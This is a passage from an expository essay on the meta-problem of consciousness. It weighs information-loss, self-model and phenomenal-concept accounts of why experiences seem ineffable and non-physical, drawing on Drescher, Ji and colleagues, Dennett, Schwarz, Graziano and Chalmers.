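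The artificial intelligence researcher Gary Drescher compares qualia to gensyms, a kind of symbol in the programming language Lisp. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Gary Drescher* (2016) summarises the idea, which comes from his book *Good and Real*. A Lisp program can check whether two variables point to the same gensym, but it may have no other information about what distinguishes one gensym from another. Drescher suggests that the brain treats sensations similarly. It has a memory system, which he calls the "Cartesian Camcorder", that records mental events for other processes to examine. This system receives the information that two sensations differ, but not their internal structure. Someone who examines red would therefore be able to tell it apart from other sensations but unable to find any parts in it.

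Drescher connects the ineffability of qualia with a lack of access, whereas philosophers have often connected it with privileged access, the idea that each of us knows our own mind in a way that nobody else can. A neuroscientist could in principle find out which pattern of neurons produces the woman's sensation of red, just as an engineer could find out where the computer stores a gensym. In this respect, the neuroscientist would know more about her sensation than she does.

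Suppose a camera registers the colour of each patch in a scene as one of 2²⁴ colours (about 16.8 million), all equally likely. Identifying that colour takes 24 bits, or the answers to 24 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. The camera's software sorts the colours into eight groups of equal size and, for each patch, sends a reporting module one token that identifies the colour's group. The module receives log₂ 8 = 3 bits and does not receive the other 21. Each token stands for 2²¹ colours (about 2.1 million), which the module cannot tell apart.

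If the module can keep records and learn words, what could it tell us about one of its tokens, which we will call "red"? The last column of the table shows how the answer changes if the module also receives a list of the distances between tokens, as in the conversation's extension of Drescher's idea.

| Question about the module's "red" | Can it answer from tokens alone? | Can it answer from tokens and distances? |
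|---|---|---|
| Does this patch have the same token as the last one? | Yes | Yes |
| Which objects have had this colour before? | Yes | Yes |
| What do people call it? | Yes, once someone has taught it the word | Yes, once someone has taught it the word |
| Is it more like orange or more like blue? | No | Yes |
| Which colours lie between it and yellow? | No | Yes |
| Is this red slightly darker than that one? | No | No |
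| How much light did each of the camera's sensors register? | No | No |
| How did the software decide that this patch was red? | No | No |

There are 28 pairs of tokens, so the list contains 28 distances. The list is the same whichever patch the camera is pointed at, so the module still receives only 3 bits about each patch and loses the other 21. But it now has information about how its tokens are related. A system can therefore learn much more about the structure of its qualities without learning anything more about the particular colour in front of it.

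People are more like the module with distances, because if our colours were plain gensyms, orange would seem no more like red than blue does. The simple version of Drescher's proposal therefore can't be right about human colour vision. In the extended version, the brain might pass on comparisons of brightness and hue, which would make colours only partly ineffable. Drescher's conversation also suggests that something similar might work for sounds, tastes and perhaps pain. He worries, though, that neuroscience and artificial intelligence may not yet be advanced enough for a convincing model of human consciousness.

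A quality space is an arrangement of qualities by similarity. Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, discuss the hypothesis that we experience each conscious sensory state in relation to other states we could have been in. They say recent findings suggest that similarities between patterns of neural activity can explain the similarities that people experience. This gives the knowledge-gap view a way to check where the distances in a quality space come from. If the brain's patterns for red and orange are more alike than its patterns for red and blue, a process that could only compare the patterns would have enough information to identify orange as the colour closer to red.

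Similarity also helps to explain what we can imagine. *Grounded Computation & Consciousness* (2024) gives the example of someone who knows cobalt blue and royal blue and can easily imagine a shade between them. A module with distances between its tokens could do something similar by marking a point halfway between two of them. But according to the paper, no description can convey an experience that resembles nothing the reader has had. Likewise, a list of distances gives the module only red's position relative to its other colours. A defender of the knowledge-gap view can agree, and add that whatever else there is to the woman's red is neural structure that she can't report.

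### Measuring what gets lost

Drescher's comparison says what kind of signal might get through. Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, try to say how much gets lost and how a brain might lose it. The group, which includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, starts from the thought that experiences seem rich, or full of detail, as well as hard to describe. They identify the richness of a state X with its entropy:

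H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that X takes the value x, and the sum runs over all the values X could take. The entropy is the average number of bits it takes to specify which one it has. If a later stage of processing produces an output Y, then the ineffability of X with respect to Y is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y:

H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y)

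The last term, the mutual information, is the information X and Y share. For the camera, H(X) is 24 bits, I(X;Y) is 3 and H(X|Y) is 21. On this definition, ineffability comes in degrees and is not mysterious.

They propose that the brain's equivalent of the sorting software is the way neural activity settles down. We can describe the activity of N neurons at any moment as a point in a space with N dimensions, and changes in that activity as a path through the space. In many networks, the paths lead to attractors, which are patterns of activity that stay roughly stable once reached. This is similar to a ball rolling to the bottom of one of several hollows in a landscape. From where the ball stops, we can tell which hollow it started in, but not where on the slopes.

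Sussillo and Barak found this behaviour in an artificial network that they had trained to remember whether the last pulse in each of three channels was positive or negative. The trained network had a separate attractor for each of the 2³ = 8 possible combinations. Its activity could vary continuously, but it settled into one of eight states, much as the camera's software reduces millions of colours to eight tokens. Recordings from the auditory cortex of mice, cited by Ji's group, provide some evidence of similar sorting in animals. Small populations of neurons switched abruptly between a few response patterns. A classifier given only the identities of these patterns identified the sounds 86.2 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent when given the full activity, so the patterns kept nearly all the information it needed to tell the sounds apart.

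To connect attractors with consciousness, Ji and colleagues use global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when it enters a limited workspace that broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. On this theory, the brain must sustain a representation for about a tenth of a second before other processes can use it. They take this to mean that speech and long-term memory receive the attractor A in which working memory settles, and not the whole path X that led there. The path determines the attractor, which gives:

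H(X) = H(A) + H(X|A)

Many different paths (X) end in the same attractor (A), so H(X|A) is greater than zero and H(A) is smaller than H(X). If S is the experience and M is what the person says about it, then H(S|M) ≥ H(S|A), because words that depend only on the attractor can't restore information the attractor lacks. Putting the experience into words loses more information. A sentence of 100 characters, drawn from a set of 256, carries at most 800 bits, and someone who reports seeing "a fat cat" leaves out its colour, its pose and the room it was in.

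These formulas do not show how much of an experience is lost before anyone describes it. They assume the path X determines the experience S, but S might depend on the attractor A alone, in which case H(S|A) would be zero and all the ineffability would come from putting the experience into words. Ji's group leaves this question open, and philosophers disagree about it. Some, including Ned Block, hold that consciousness contains much more than working memory makes available for report, while others think it contains no more than working memory does.

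This gives two explanations of ineffability. If the experience corresponds to the signal that gets through, as in Drescher's model, red is hard to describe because the signal has so little structure. If it corresponds to the earlier, richer activity, red is hard to describe because there is too much to say. The first explanation seems better suited to a plain patch of colour, and the second to a crowded street. Both could be true of different aspects of experience, but a system that received only simple tokens would have no obvious reason to say that its experience was rich.

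This is a general problem for accounts based on loss, because a system can lose information without registering that any is missing. The camera's module has lost 21 bits about every patch, but nothing in the tokens indicates this. Ji's group suggests that an attractor could carry an estimate of the size of its basin, the set of states that lead to it, and so indicate roughly how much detail has been lost. They apply the idea to George Sperling's 1960 experiments, in which people glimpsed a grid of characters. If prompted immediately afterwards, people could usually report any one row of about four characters, but then they could not report the others. They still said they had seen more characters than they could name. On the proposed explanation, working memory held the prompted row, a summary of the grid and an estimate of what the summary left out, so they were right to say they had seen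 more. The explanation is plausible, but the model shows only that an attractor could carry such an estimate.

*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) offers a social explanation of why the loss bothers us. It contrasts the tens of megabits per second that flow through the optic nerve with the few hundred bits per second of conscious report, a ratio of roughly a hundred thousand to one. The paper argues that people want others to understand their experiences, so we keep attending to what words fail to capture, and we find consciousness puzzling because we are uncomfortable never conveying it. This could explain why people write poems about sunsets, but it is less clear why the same discomfort would make someone think that neuroscience had left something out.

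#### Mary and the other listener

Ineffability also arises between people. For this case, Ji and colleagues change their measure, because entropy depends only on statistics. If Bob happened to think about Beethoven whenever Alice thought about tennis, his thoughts would be a perfect guide to hers in the statistical sense, though they would have nothing in common. Kolmogorov complexity avoids this. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it has y as an input. The ineffability of Alice's experience to Bob is then roughly the amount of extra instruction that it would take to reconstruct the experience from her words and Bob's brain. On average this amount is at most

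H(S|m) + K(p_A|p_B) + c

where m is Alice's message, p_A and p_B describe how the two brains behave, and c is a constant. The second term measures how hard it is to get from a description of Bob's brain to a description of Alice's. It supports the common belief that people who are like us understand us more easily, though only up to a point, since the formula gives a maximum. Two people with very different brains might communicate badly, but it does not follow that they must.

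Ji's group applies this result to Mary. She has memorised how brains respond to colour, but her own brain has never responded that way. It therefore remains unlike Alice's, and what Alice says doesn't help her much. On this account, Mary gains a new way of functioning when she leaves the room. The group considers this closest to Lewis's view that she gains an ability.

The theory is difficult to apply to Mary. Jackson stipulates that her knowledge is complete, and that knowledge is stored in her brain. A program given a full description of her brain would therefore also have her description of Alice's brain, and it could presumably reconstruct Alice's experience with little further instruction. By this measure, the experience should be almost fully effable to Mary while she is still in the room. If she still lacks something, it is not information in the sense that the theory measures. A defender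 of the ability reply can accept this, but then the explanation rests on the ability and the formula adds little.

### Categories that only one system can apply

In *Virtual Machines and Consciousness* (2003), Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley give a reason for ineffability that does not depend on a narrow channel. They imagine an agent that monitors its own internal states and sorts them into categories without a teacher, as some neural networks sort their inputs. The categories are useful to the agent only for classifying what its own monitors detect. Each category's meaning to the agent therefore depends on its other categories and on the history that produced them.

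Suppose two robots develop in this way. They can agree on how to use the word "red" for tomatoes, because each can point to a tomato and correct the other. But neither can point its internal monitors at the other's states. If the first robot classifies one of its own states as C, it can ask whether the second has a state that plays a similar part in the second robot's system of categories. Sloman and Chrisley argue that it can't sensibly ask whether that state is itself a C, even if the robots have the same design and identical histories. They compare this to asking whether places in two frames of reference are the same when the frames are moving relative to each other.

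Human descriptions of sensations seem to have a similar limit. Li and Zhang (2025) note in *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* that describing a pain as the feeling of a needle prick only relates one sensation to another. A listener who agrees with the description has similar associations, but not necessarily a similar sensation.

Despite this privacy, an engineer could print out both robots' programs, describe exactly how each category works and say which ones correspond. The engineer would not be using category C, because that requires the first robot's monitors, but it is hard to name a fact about the robot that the printout would omit. The word "here" works in much the same way. I can't use it to refer to the place where you are standing, but I can still find out where that is. If sensory concepts work like this, the failure of translation shows that we can't take up each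 other's point of view, but it leaves open whether science could describe everything about that point of view.

In *Quining Qualia* (1988), Dennett says that if I wonder whether your blue is my blue, I can coherently be wondering whether we would tell colours apart in about the same way under many different conditions. We might not, but ordinary tests could settle it. Dennett denies that these tests would leave anything out, so on his view the question is much more tractable than Kleiner thinks.

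### Hearing the parts of a note

Dennett accepts that experiences are ineffable in practice. He gives the example of a birdwatcher who has read that the osprey makes a series of short, sharp, cheeping whistles and sounds annoyed. This description rules out many birds but still fits a wide range of calls that the birdwatcher could tell apart. When he hears an osprey, he can pick out its call far more precisely than the description allowed, and he may feel that he has discovered a quality no words could capture.

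Dennett compares what we do when we seem to point inwardly at a quality to a trick used by the spies Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. They tore a Jello box in two so that two people could identify each other by matching the halves. The torn edge was too irregular for anyone to describe well enough for a forger to copy, yet its shape was an entirely public property. The easiest way to specify the shape was to hold up the other half and say that it was whatever fitted that half. Dennett thinks we similarly refer to a complicated property of the world by means of whatever in our nervous system responds to it.

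This helps reconcile simple signals with rich experiences. Whether the two halves of the box fit is one bit of information, but a description of the shape that makes them fit would be very long. A token for the osprey's call could likewise be simple even though the conditions that produce it are very complicated. Dennett suggests that the physical difference between imagining a purple cow and imagining a green one might be a single zero or one in one of the brain's registers, though the difference in what we would then say and do could still be large.

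If a quality seems simple only because we can't break down our response to it, training might change how it seems. Dennett invites the reader to try this with a guitar:

1. Pluck the low E string and listen. Many people hear a single guitar-like sound without describable parts.
2. Pluck it again while resting a finger lightly over the octave fret. This produces a harmonic, a purer sound an octave higher.
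3. Pluck the open string once more. The harmonic is now audible as a part of the original note.

The listener was already responding to the overtones, since they make a guitar sound different from a lute or a harpsichord, but only later became able to pick one out. Dennett thinks wine tasters and musicians develop the same kind of ability through training. He thinks there is a limit at any time to what a person can distinguish, and that this limit determines what seems simple to that person, but that it is a mistake to infer from there being some limit that any quality is absolutely indescribable.

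The guitar is better evidence for the knowledge-gap view than the camera, because it involves a change in a human experience. When more detail became available to the listener, the sound seemed less simple, as the view predicts. But this shows only what happens when the information has already reached the brain, as the ear's information about the overtones had, and attention can use it. Colour vision discards much of its information earlier, because the eye's three types of cone cell reduce a whole spectrum to three responses. A pure yellow light can therefore look exactly like a mixture of red and green light, and when it does, no training will let a person see the difference. It is also unclear whether training could make anyone notice the cones' separate contributions to a patch of red.

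A defender of the residue view can also accept what happens in the guitar example. The listener has analysed one sound into a lower part and a higher part, but each part still sounds a certain way. Further training might divide them again, but one could then ask why the smaller parts sound the way they do. Dennett can answer that nobody has found a part that could never be analysed further. His opponent can reply, using the argument from structure and dynamics, that the analysis yields only more relations between sounds.

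### Loss without experience

The camera's module has much of what this first step requires. It can detect no parts in its red, and if we programmed it to describe its tokens, it would have to report that red is red and that it can add only some comparisons with other colours. Information loss explains well why it could report no more, and probably explains much of why we find it so hard to say more ourselves. Yet few people would conclude that there is something it is like to be the module.

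The formulas for richness and ineffability apply to any system that passes on less than it receives, so they don't show whether a system has experiences. A doctor's summary of a long illness loses information too. Ji and colleagues bring in experience through a separate assumption, that a function takes the path of neural activity as its input and gives the conscious experience as its output. They treat the experience as something like a list of numbers marking a point in a space of possible experiences. Someone who thinks qualia leave something unexplained will ask why such a function exists, and whether the numbers describe what an experience is like or only identify it. Ji and colleagues claim progress towards a physical explanation of richness and ineffability, but allow that their model may not settle every question about the explanatory gap.

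Many defenders of the knowledge-gap view would reply that they only set out to explain why we believe in an extra ingredient, not the ingredient itself. But the loss of information does not yet explain that belief either. A witness may recognize a face among thousands but be unable to describe it to a police artist. The face is ineffable to him in every sense that these theories define, yet he doesn't suspect that the shape of its nose is nonphysical.

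## From missing information to the belief in a special quality

The witness doesn't know how he recognises a face, but this doesn't make the face look peculiar to him. Missing information usually has no appearance of its own. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, which has no receptors at that point. Someone who closes one eye can't detect light from the part of the scene that falls on the open eye's blind spot, yet sees no hole there. If that part is on a striped wall, the stripes seem to continue through it.

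The main objection to explaining qualia by lost information alone is that the loss does not explain why there seems to be a quality for the woman to describe. A defender of the knowledge-gap view might reply that the blind spot does have an appearance, because the brain fills it in to match its surroundings. But then the filling-in produces the stripes, and the missing signals explain only why the brain has to fill anything in. If qualia work in a similar way, we still need to find what does the filling in.

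### The headless woman

In 1968 the philosopher David Armstrong compared our view of our own minds to a stage illusion. A sheet covers a woman's head, and the audience, unable to see her head, seems to see a headless woman. Armstrong suggested that we make the same mistake about consciousness. We do not introspect that it is a brain process, and so we come to think we introspect that it is not one. Thomas Hobbes had accused certain metaphysicians of a similar mistake in 1655. He wrote that they inferred that thinking needs no body because they could consider thinking without considering the body.

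Chalmers objects that people do not usually take this step. In a crowd, one person often blocks our view of another's head, but nobody looks headless. He argues that something special must happen in the stage illusion to make someone look headless, and that the same is true of consciousness. He adds that beliefs are just as opaque as sensations. When the woman reflects on her belief that Canberra is in Australia, she learns nothing about the neurons that store it. Yet she is little tempted to say that the belief has an extra quality that neuroscience will miss.

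These objections give us two tests for any explanation of our problem intuitions. It must explain why sensations seem non-physical, not just why they don't seem physical (the step test). It must also explain why beliefs don't puzzle us in the same way, even though we understand them no better by introspection (the belief test).

The stage illusion may offer a hint about the step test. It works because the audience don't notice the sheet and so think they have a clear view of the place where a head should be. In a crowd, we know that our view is blocked. Failing to find something seems like finding that it is absent only when we believe we would have seen it if it were there. Armstrong's diagnosis would therefore work much better if people assumed that introspection shows them everything about a sensation. But we would then have to explain why people make this assumption about sensations and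 not about beliefs.

Chalmers once gave a large role to a related idea, immediate knowledge. Suppose a computer reports a green object in front of it. If we ask why, it can answer that it is representing a green object. If we ask why it says that, it may have no further reason to give, because it has no access to the processes that put it into this state. A system that expects reasons for its claims might then treat the state as something it knows directly, and represent it as primitive. But a system that reports its own beliefs has no further reasons to give either. The philosopher Andy Clark suggested in 2000 that sensations differ from beliefs because we have direct access to which sense is involved, such as sight rather than smell. Chalmers replies that we also have direct access to whether we believe something or want it, so it is unclear why access to the sense involved should matter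 so much more.

### Qualities as convenient labels

Colours raise a smaller puzzle of the same kind. The tomato's surface seems to have a simple redness, but physicists find only that it reflects some wavelengths better than others. Chalmers describes how a visual system could come to represent such a quality. The system needs to track which objects are alike, but it has hardly any information about their physical properties. Storing the similarity of each pair separately would take 4,950 entries for 100 objects, while placing each object on three scales (red to green, blue to yellow, and brightness) takes only 300 numbers. Two objects are then alike if their numbers are close. Because these scales are independent of the ones the system uses for position in space, the qualities seem irreducible to physical ones.

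Hall (2007), in *Phenomenal Properties as Dummy Properties*, argues that nothing has the qualities that such a system represents. These "dummy properties" belong neither to the tomato nor to the experience of it. Some physicalists think there is nothing more to a sensory experience than what it represents. Hall argues that they can still allow two people to see colours swapped when they look at the same tomato, because the two can represent it as having different dummy properties. He thinks a physicalist should probably say that these properties do not exist and that there are only experiences of them. This removes the redness from the tomato but leaves the woman's experience of redness, which the hard problem was about, unexplained.

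Derk Pereboom (2011) applies the same idea to introspection, which would encode similarities between brain states on its own scales. Each sensation would then seem to have a simple, irreducible quality that it doesn't have.

This improves on Armstrong's diagnosis because introspection now represents something positive, rather than just failing to represent neurons. It is less clear whether the quality would seem non-physical. A weather map shows air pressure on a scale that is independent of position, but no meteorologist concludes that pressure is non-physical. A defender of Pereboom can answer that meteorologists have other ways to find out what pressure is, whereas in introspection we have only the scale.

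The proposal also has an answer to the belief test. We represent a belief as a relation to a content, such as that the cat is on the mat, and we can build this content from concepts we already use for cats and mats, so beliefs need no new scale. But this answer assumes that sensations seem to us to have simple qualities of their own, and many philosophers reject this. They say that when the woman attends to her experience of the tomato, she finds the redness of the tomato and her awareness of it. If they are right, vision has already supplied the only quality involved, and it is hard to see what further quality introspection would add.

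Most people can accept easily enough that tomatoes lack the redness they seem to have, but find it much harder to accept that their own experiences lack the qualities they seem to have. Chalmers, following the philosopher François Kammerer, calls this the resistance problem. An account that traces both supposed mistakes to the same labelling trick does not explain why people respond to them so differently.

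### A robot that needs imaginary facts

Wolfgang Schwarz reaches a similar extra dimension of qualities from a general problem about learning. In *Imaginary Foundations* (Schwarz, 2018), he imagines a robot that assigns probabilities to claims about its surroundings. On the standard Bayesian rule, when the robot learns E, its new probability for any claim A should equal its old probability for A given E:

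P_new(A) = P_old(A | E)

The rule makes the robot certain of E. When the robot glimpses a tablecloth in a dim room, E can't be "the cloth is green", because a white cloth under green light might send the same signal.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey tried to describe learning without certainty. On his view, the glimpse might directly set the probability of green to 0.6 and of blue to 0.4, and the robot would adjust its other beliefs to fit. Rudolf Carnap asked him in 1957 where such numbers would come from, and Schwarz thinks nobody has found a plausible answer. Suppose one look raises the probability of green from 0.3 to 0.6. A second look from the same place should change very little, while an equally poor look from another angle should change more. The robot's probabilities for the colour of the cloth do not distinguish these cases, so it also needs some way to register what kind of signal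 it has received before.

Schwarz therefore gives the robot a new proposition for each signal, which works as a tag. When the signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of the tag and updates everything else by the standard rule. He calls these propositions imaginary, by analogy with imaginary numbers, because they do not describe a way the world might be. In his example, the robot begins by giving red, green and blue a probability of 1/3 each. It expects the tag I with probability 1/4 if the cloth is green, and 1/8 if it is red or blue. Then the signal arrives:

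| Colour | Probability before | Probability of I, given the colour | The two multiplied | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/8 | 1/24 | 1/4 |
| Green | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| Blue | 1/3 | 1/8 | 1/24 | 1/4 |

The multiplied values add up to 1/6, which was the robot's probability for I before it looked. Dividing each value by 1/6 gives the last column. The probability of I rises from 1/6 to 1. If the robot looks again from the same place, it already expects I whatever colour the cloth is, so the second signal barely affects the last column. If it treated the second look as new evidence, it would wrongly raise the probability of green to 2/3.

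A tag can be as simple as a letter of the alphabet. Engineers could replace the robot's photoreceptors with ones that produce different signals, and they would only have to change which signal goes with which tag. The tag therefore need not contain any information about electrochemistry. Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, gives the example of a stimulus that involves the release of glutamate. A system that is unsure whether its sensors are releasing glutamate will not find out merely by receiving the stimulus.

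He thinks the brain first compresses the signal from the retina into features such as edges, shapes and colours, and that the tags mark these features rather than every pattern of retinal activity. A million receptors that each distinguish ten kinds of light could produce 10^1,000,000 patterns, too many to tag individually. The brain might then use the same features to describe objects, which would explain why redness seems to be on the tomato.

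To the robot, reality would seem to have an extra dimension. Perception would make the robot certain about this dimension but not about anything else, and no amount of physical information would settle the same facts. If the robot could speak and began to theorise about itself, it might conclude that physics is incomplete, even though its world was entirely physical.

Schwarz uses this to explain the intuitions about Mary and zombies. Let X be the physical state that red things cause in people, and I_R the tag that goes with X in Mary's brain. While she is in her room, P(I_R | X) is well below 1, so she can know that she will be in state X tomorrow and still be unsure whether I_R will be true. When she sees a red chip, she becomes certain of I_R, but she can't tell that she is in X unless someone tells her the colour. Zombies seem conceivable because the complete physical truth is consistent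 with both I_R and its negation.

Schwarz can also explain an intuition that dualists find awkward. It seems possible that burning a finger could have felt the way seeing a flower does, and vice versa, but such a world seems far more bizarre than one with different laws of physics. On his account, we can conceive of the swap because the tags are logically independent of the facts about fingers and flowers. But we give the swapped world almost no probability, because perception would be useless unless we treated each tag from the start as strong evidence for a narrow range of causes.

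This is the best answer so far to the step test, because it gives a reason why some facts would seem both certain and independent of physics. It also does well on the belief test. The robot needs to tag incoming signals, but it has no need to tag its beliefs, because they are what the signals change. The account is weaker on how the tags affect our thoughts. Sensor variables of this sort are standard in artificial intelligence, and ordinary programs that use them do not output claims that physics is incomplete. Schwarz says the model gives perceivers no special introspective access to the imaginary propositions, and that being certain of one is not a belief in the sense that involves concepts and speech. Some further process must therefore let the tags influence what people think and say about their experiences.

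Kammerer doubts that we are certain in the way the model predicts. People can mistake a sudden cold sensation for pain, and they believe their visual field is more detailed than it is. Schwarz, in *Kammerer on acquaintance and certainty*, replies that these may be mistakes in classifying an experience. He might miscount the 14 pens on his desk, but he can still rule out that he is experiencing skiing down a slope. He concedes that his model can't account for some cases, such as a patient with a split brain who doesn't know what the other half is experiencing. No brain could carry out the full calculation, so he claims only that we work somewhat like the robot.

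Another of Kammerer's objections is harder to meet. We are certain of simple truths in mathematics, and people with some delusions are certain of very strange things, but neither kind of certainty makes its object seem directly present in the way a pain does. Schwarz agrees that certainty doesn't always have this effect, but he thinks the way it arises in his model, straight from a stimulus without inference, might explain why experiences seem to be revealed to us. Kammerer answers that this explanation would work equally well if we were only highly confident, so certainty seems to contribute nothing to it.

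### A simplified model of attention

If the woman finds only the redness of the tomato and her awareness of it, a theory should also explain why the awareness seems special. Chalmers imagines a robot looking at a red square. Light, sensors and many stages of processing connect the robot to the square, but it has little use for a record of all this. Its self-model might simply represent it as seeing the square, as though seeing were a basic relation with no parts.

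The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory has much the same structure. Attention is, roughly, the deeper processing of some signals at the expense of others. Graziano thinks the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, which he calls the attention schema. His slogan, from 2013, is that "awareness is a model of attention". When the woman attends to the tomato, the schema leaves out the competition between signals and represents her as simply aware of a tomato. She says she is aware of it because her words draw on the schema.

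Graziano's attention schema theory explains why awareness would seem simple, but it has trouble explaining the step from missing information to the belief in a special quality. Graziano sometimes says that the schema describes awareness as ethereal, but Chalmers points out that he does not really explain why it should. The schema could leave out the physical details without describing awareness as ethereal, just as a railway timetable leaves out the engines but does not describe the trains as moving without them.

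Chalmers also doubts that awareness is a model of attention. We seem to be aware of things at the edge of our view that we are not attending to. People also find unconscious perception strange when they first hear of it, which suggests that they had assumed all perception was conscious. He would therefore call awareness a simplified model of perception, or of mental representation in general. Either version still has to explain why belief doesn't puzzle us in the same way, since believing is also a complicated relation that a self-model could represent as simple. Perhaps a self-model can represent what beliefs do more easily than what awareness does. Or perhaps we are most puzzled when a simple relation is combined with a simple quality, as when we see red.

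Researchers have built attention schemas into artificial neural networks to test what they are useful for. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes an experiment with agents that use the attention mechanism of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One agent, the sender, sorted images into categories, while another, the receiver, learned to classify the sender's state of attention. The experimenters compared all four combinations of sender and receiver with and without a schema, meaning a learned ability to predict one's own attention. If receivers with a schema do better, then learning to model one's own attention helps with modelling someone else's. If the attention of senders with a schema is easier to classify, then having a schema also changes attention itself. Either benefit would help explain why an attention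 schema might evolve. But the experiment cannot help the theory with the step test, because neither result would show that a schema represents attention as something non-physical.

Aksyuk (2023), in *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures*, proposes that the self-model represents a process of learning. Suppose the brain perceives something red, something loud, a car and a position on the left. If it predicted none of these and they persist together, it quickly adds a single new cause, this car, to its model of the world to account for them all. Aksyuk identifies the contents of consciousness with such new combinations, and phenomenal experience with the way the learning system models its own functioning. This might help with the belief test, because an old belief about Canberra isn't an unexpected combination of perceptions. But it mainly specifies which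 states the self-model would cover, and we would still need to know why the model makes them seem non-physical.

### The Cartesian Camcorder

Drescher's memory system, the Cartesian Camcorder, addresses another intuition, that sensations are conscious in themselves. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he supposes that sensations and thoughts are unconscious when they first occur. The Camcorder records some of them, and other parts of the mind can replay a recording immediately or later. Being conscious of an event is replaying it. The recordings represent an event in terms of the person's existing concepts, including how it relates to her and to other things, rather than preserving raw signals. Replaying a recording is itself a mental event, so the Camcorder can record that too, just as people can film themselves watching a film.

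Suppose the woman wants to check whether her sensation of red is conscious. She has to replay it, and replaying it makes her conscious of it, just as opening a refrigerator turns on the light inside. She therefore always finds that the sensation is conscious, and concludes that it was conscious all along.

This is a good explanation of why consciousness seems intrinsic to sensations, but it does not pass either test by itself. People who are wrong about the refrigerator light do not conclude that it is non-physical. The Camcorder also records thoughts as well as sensations, so our thoughts should seem just as mysterious. Drescher could answer by adding his comparison with gensyms. A recorded thought would have parts that the woman can identify, while a recorded sensation would contain a token with no parts that she can find. But then the token, rather than the Camcorder, would explain the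 difference between sensations and beliefs, and Drescher would still have to explain why a token without discernible parts would seem non-physical. Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed him for Open Philanthropy, thinks it somewhat plausible that the Camcorder, gensyms and some simple self-modelling could together produce something like human consciousness. Drescher agrees that combining mechanisms in this way might be productive.

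### Combining the mechanisms

The proposals have different strengths, which is a reason to combine them:

| Proposal | What goes in | What comes out | Step test | Belief test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headless woman (Armstrong) | No information about the mechanism | A judgment that there is no physical mechanism | Fails, unless we assume introspection shows everything | Fails |
| Primitive qualities (Pereboom) | Similarities between brain states | A simple quality for each sensation | Partly passes | Passes if sensations seem to have simple qualities |
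| Imaginary propositions (Schwarz) | Sensory signals | Certainty about something that physical facts don't settle | Passes if the tags can influence thought and speech | Passes |
| Attention schema (Graziano) | The brain's control of attention | A simple relation of awareness | Partly passes | Unclear |
| Cartesian Camcorder (Drescher) | Recorded sensations and thoughts | Events that seem conscious in themselves | Fails | Fails without gensyms |

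Chalmers builds his own sketch from several of these parts. In the case of the woman and the tomato, it goes roughly like this:

1. Her introspective model represents her mental states with concepts that are largely independent of her physical concepts and that show her nothing of the underlying mechanisms.
2. Her visual system attributes a primitive quality, redness, to the tomato.
3. Her introspective model represents her as standing in a primitive relation, awareness, to that redness.
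4. She seems to know immediately that she is aware of redness, and she has a sense of being acquainted with it.

The sense of acquaintance has two elements. The woman's experience seems directly present to her, and introspection seems to reveal its full nature. Chalmers thinks this is perhaps the best answer to the belief test, because we arguably do not feel acquainted with our beliefs in this way. It would also supply the reason missing from Armstrong's diagnosis. If the woman takes introspection to reveal the whole nature of her experience, and it reveals no neurons, she has a reason to conclude that the experience is not made of neurons.

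The sketch therefore relies heavily on the sense of acquaintance, and Chalmers says that why we have this sense still needs to be explained. Schwarz's tags might explain it, since they would provide new information without inference, but Kammerer's objections concern this part of Schwarz's account. Without such an explanation, the sketch passes the belief test only by assuming a difference between sensations and beliefs that is nearly as puzzling as the one it was meant to explain.

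The sketch leaves open whether the woman's experience is what it seems to be. A realist, who believes that it is, can accept all four steps as a description of how real consciousness appears to introspection, while an illusionist can accept them as a description of the illusion. Chalmers, a realist, admits that in some respects the sketch is closer to a detailed statement of what needs explaining than to an explanation.

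## Whether introspection shows what experience is

In Chalmers's sketch, the woman takes introspection to reveal the whole nature of her experience. If she is right, the knowledge-gap view is false, because nothing about her experience is hidden from her and she finds no neurons in it. Type-B materialists therefore have to say that she is wrong. They still think that her experience is real, not an illusion, and that she knows what it is like without knowing that it is a brain state.

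Physicalists usually explain this by saying that she has two unconnected concepts of one state, a phenomenal concept and a neuroscientific one. Daniel Stoljar named this approach the phenomenal concept strategy. Chalmers rejects it but thinks it is perhaps the most attractive option for physicalists. If it worked, we would still not know why the activity of those neurons feels like anything, but we would have a physical explanation of why we can't find out.

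Many physicalists once held that all our concepts of experience are concepts of causal roles, which would make zombies inconceivable. Critics replied that we can conceive of zombies and of swapped colours, and that we do so with concepts of what experiences are like. According to Byrne's *Do Phenomenal Concepts Misrepresent*, it has been fairly orthodox since the 1990s for physicalists to concede that we have such concepts.

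### One state, two concepts

Two concepts can refer to the same thing even if no reasoning connects them. Polcyn (2007), in *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts*, gives the example of alcohol and CH3CH2OH. Someone can know that a bottle contains CH3CH2OH without knowing that it contains alcohol, even though they are the same substance.

The example also shows why the materialist's task is difficult. We think of alcohol as something that intoxicates and of CH3CH2OH as something with a certain chemical structure, so each concept picks out the liquid by a different property. Levin (2006), in *What is a Phenomenal Concept?*, sets out an argument that two unconnected concepts of one thing must always work this way, since otherwise nobody could explain how they came to refer to the same thing. Suppose Mary's new concept picks out a brain state by one of its properties. She could not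 have worked out this property from anything she knew in her room, so it seems to be non-physical. The materialist, who denies that the brain state has an extra quality, would then need such a quality to explain how Mary's concept refers to that state.

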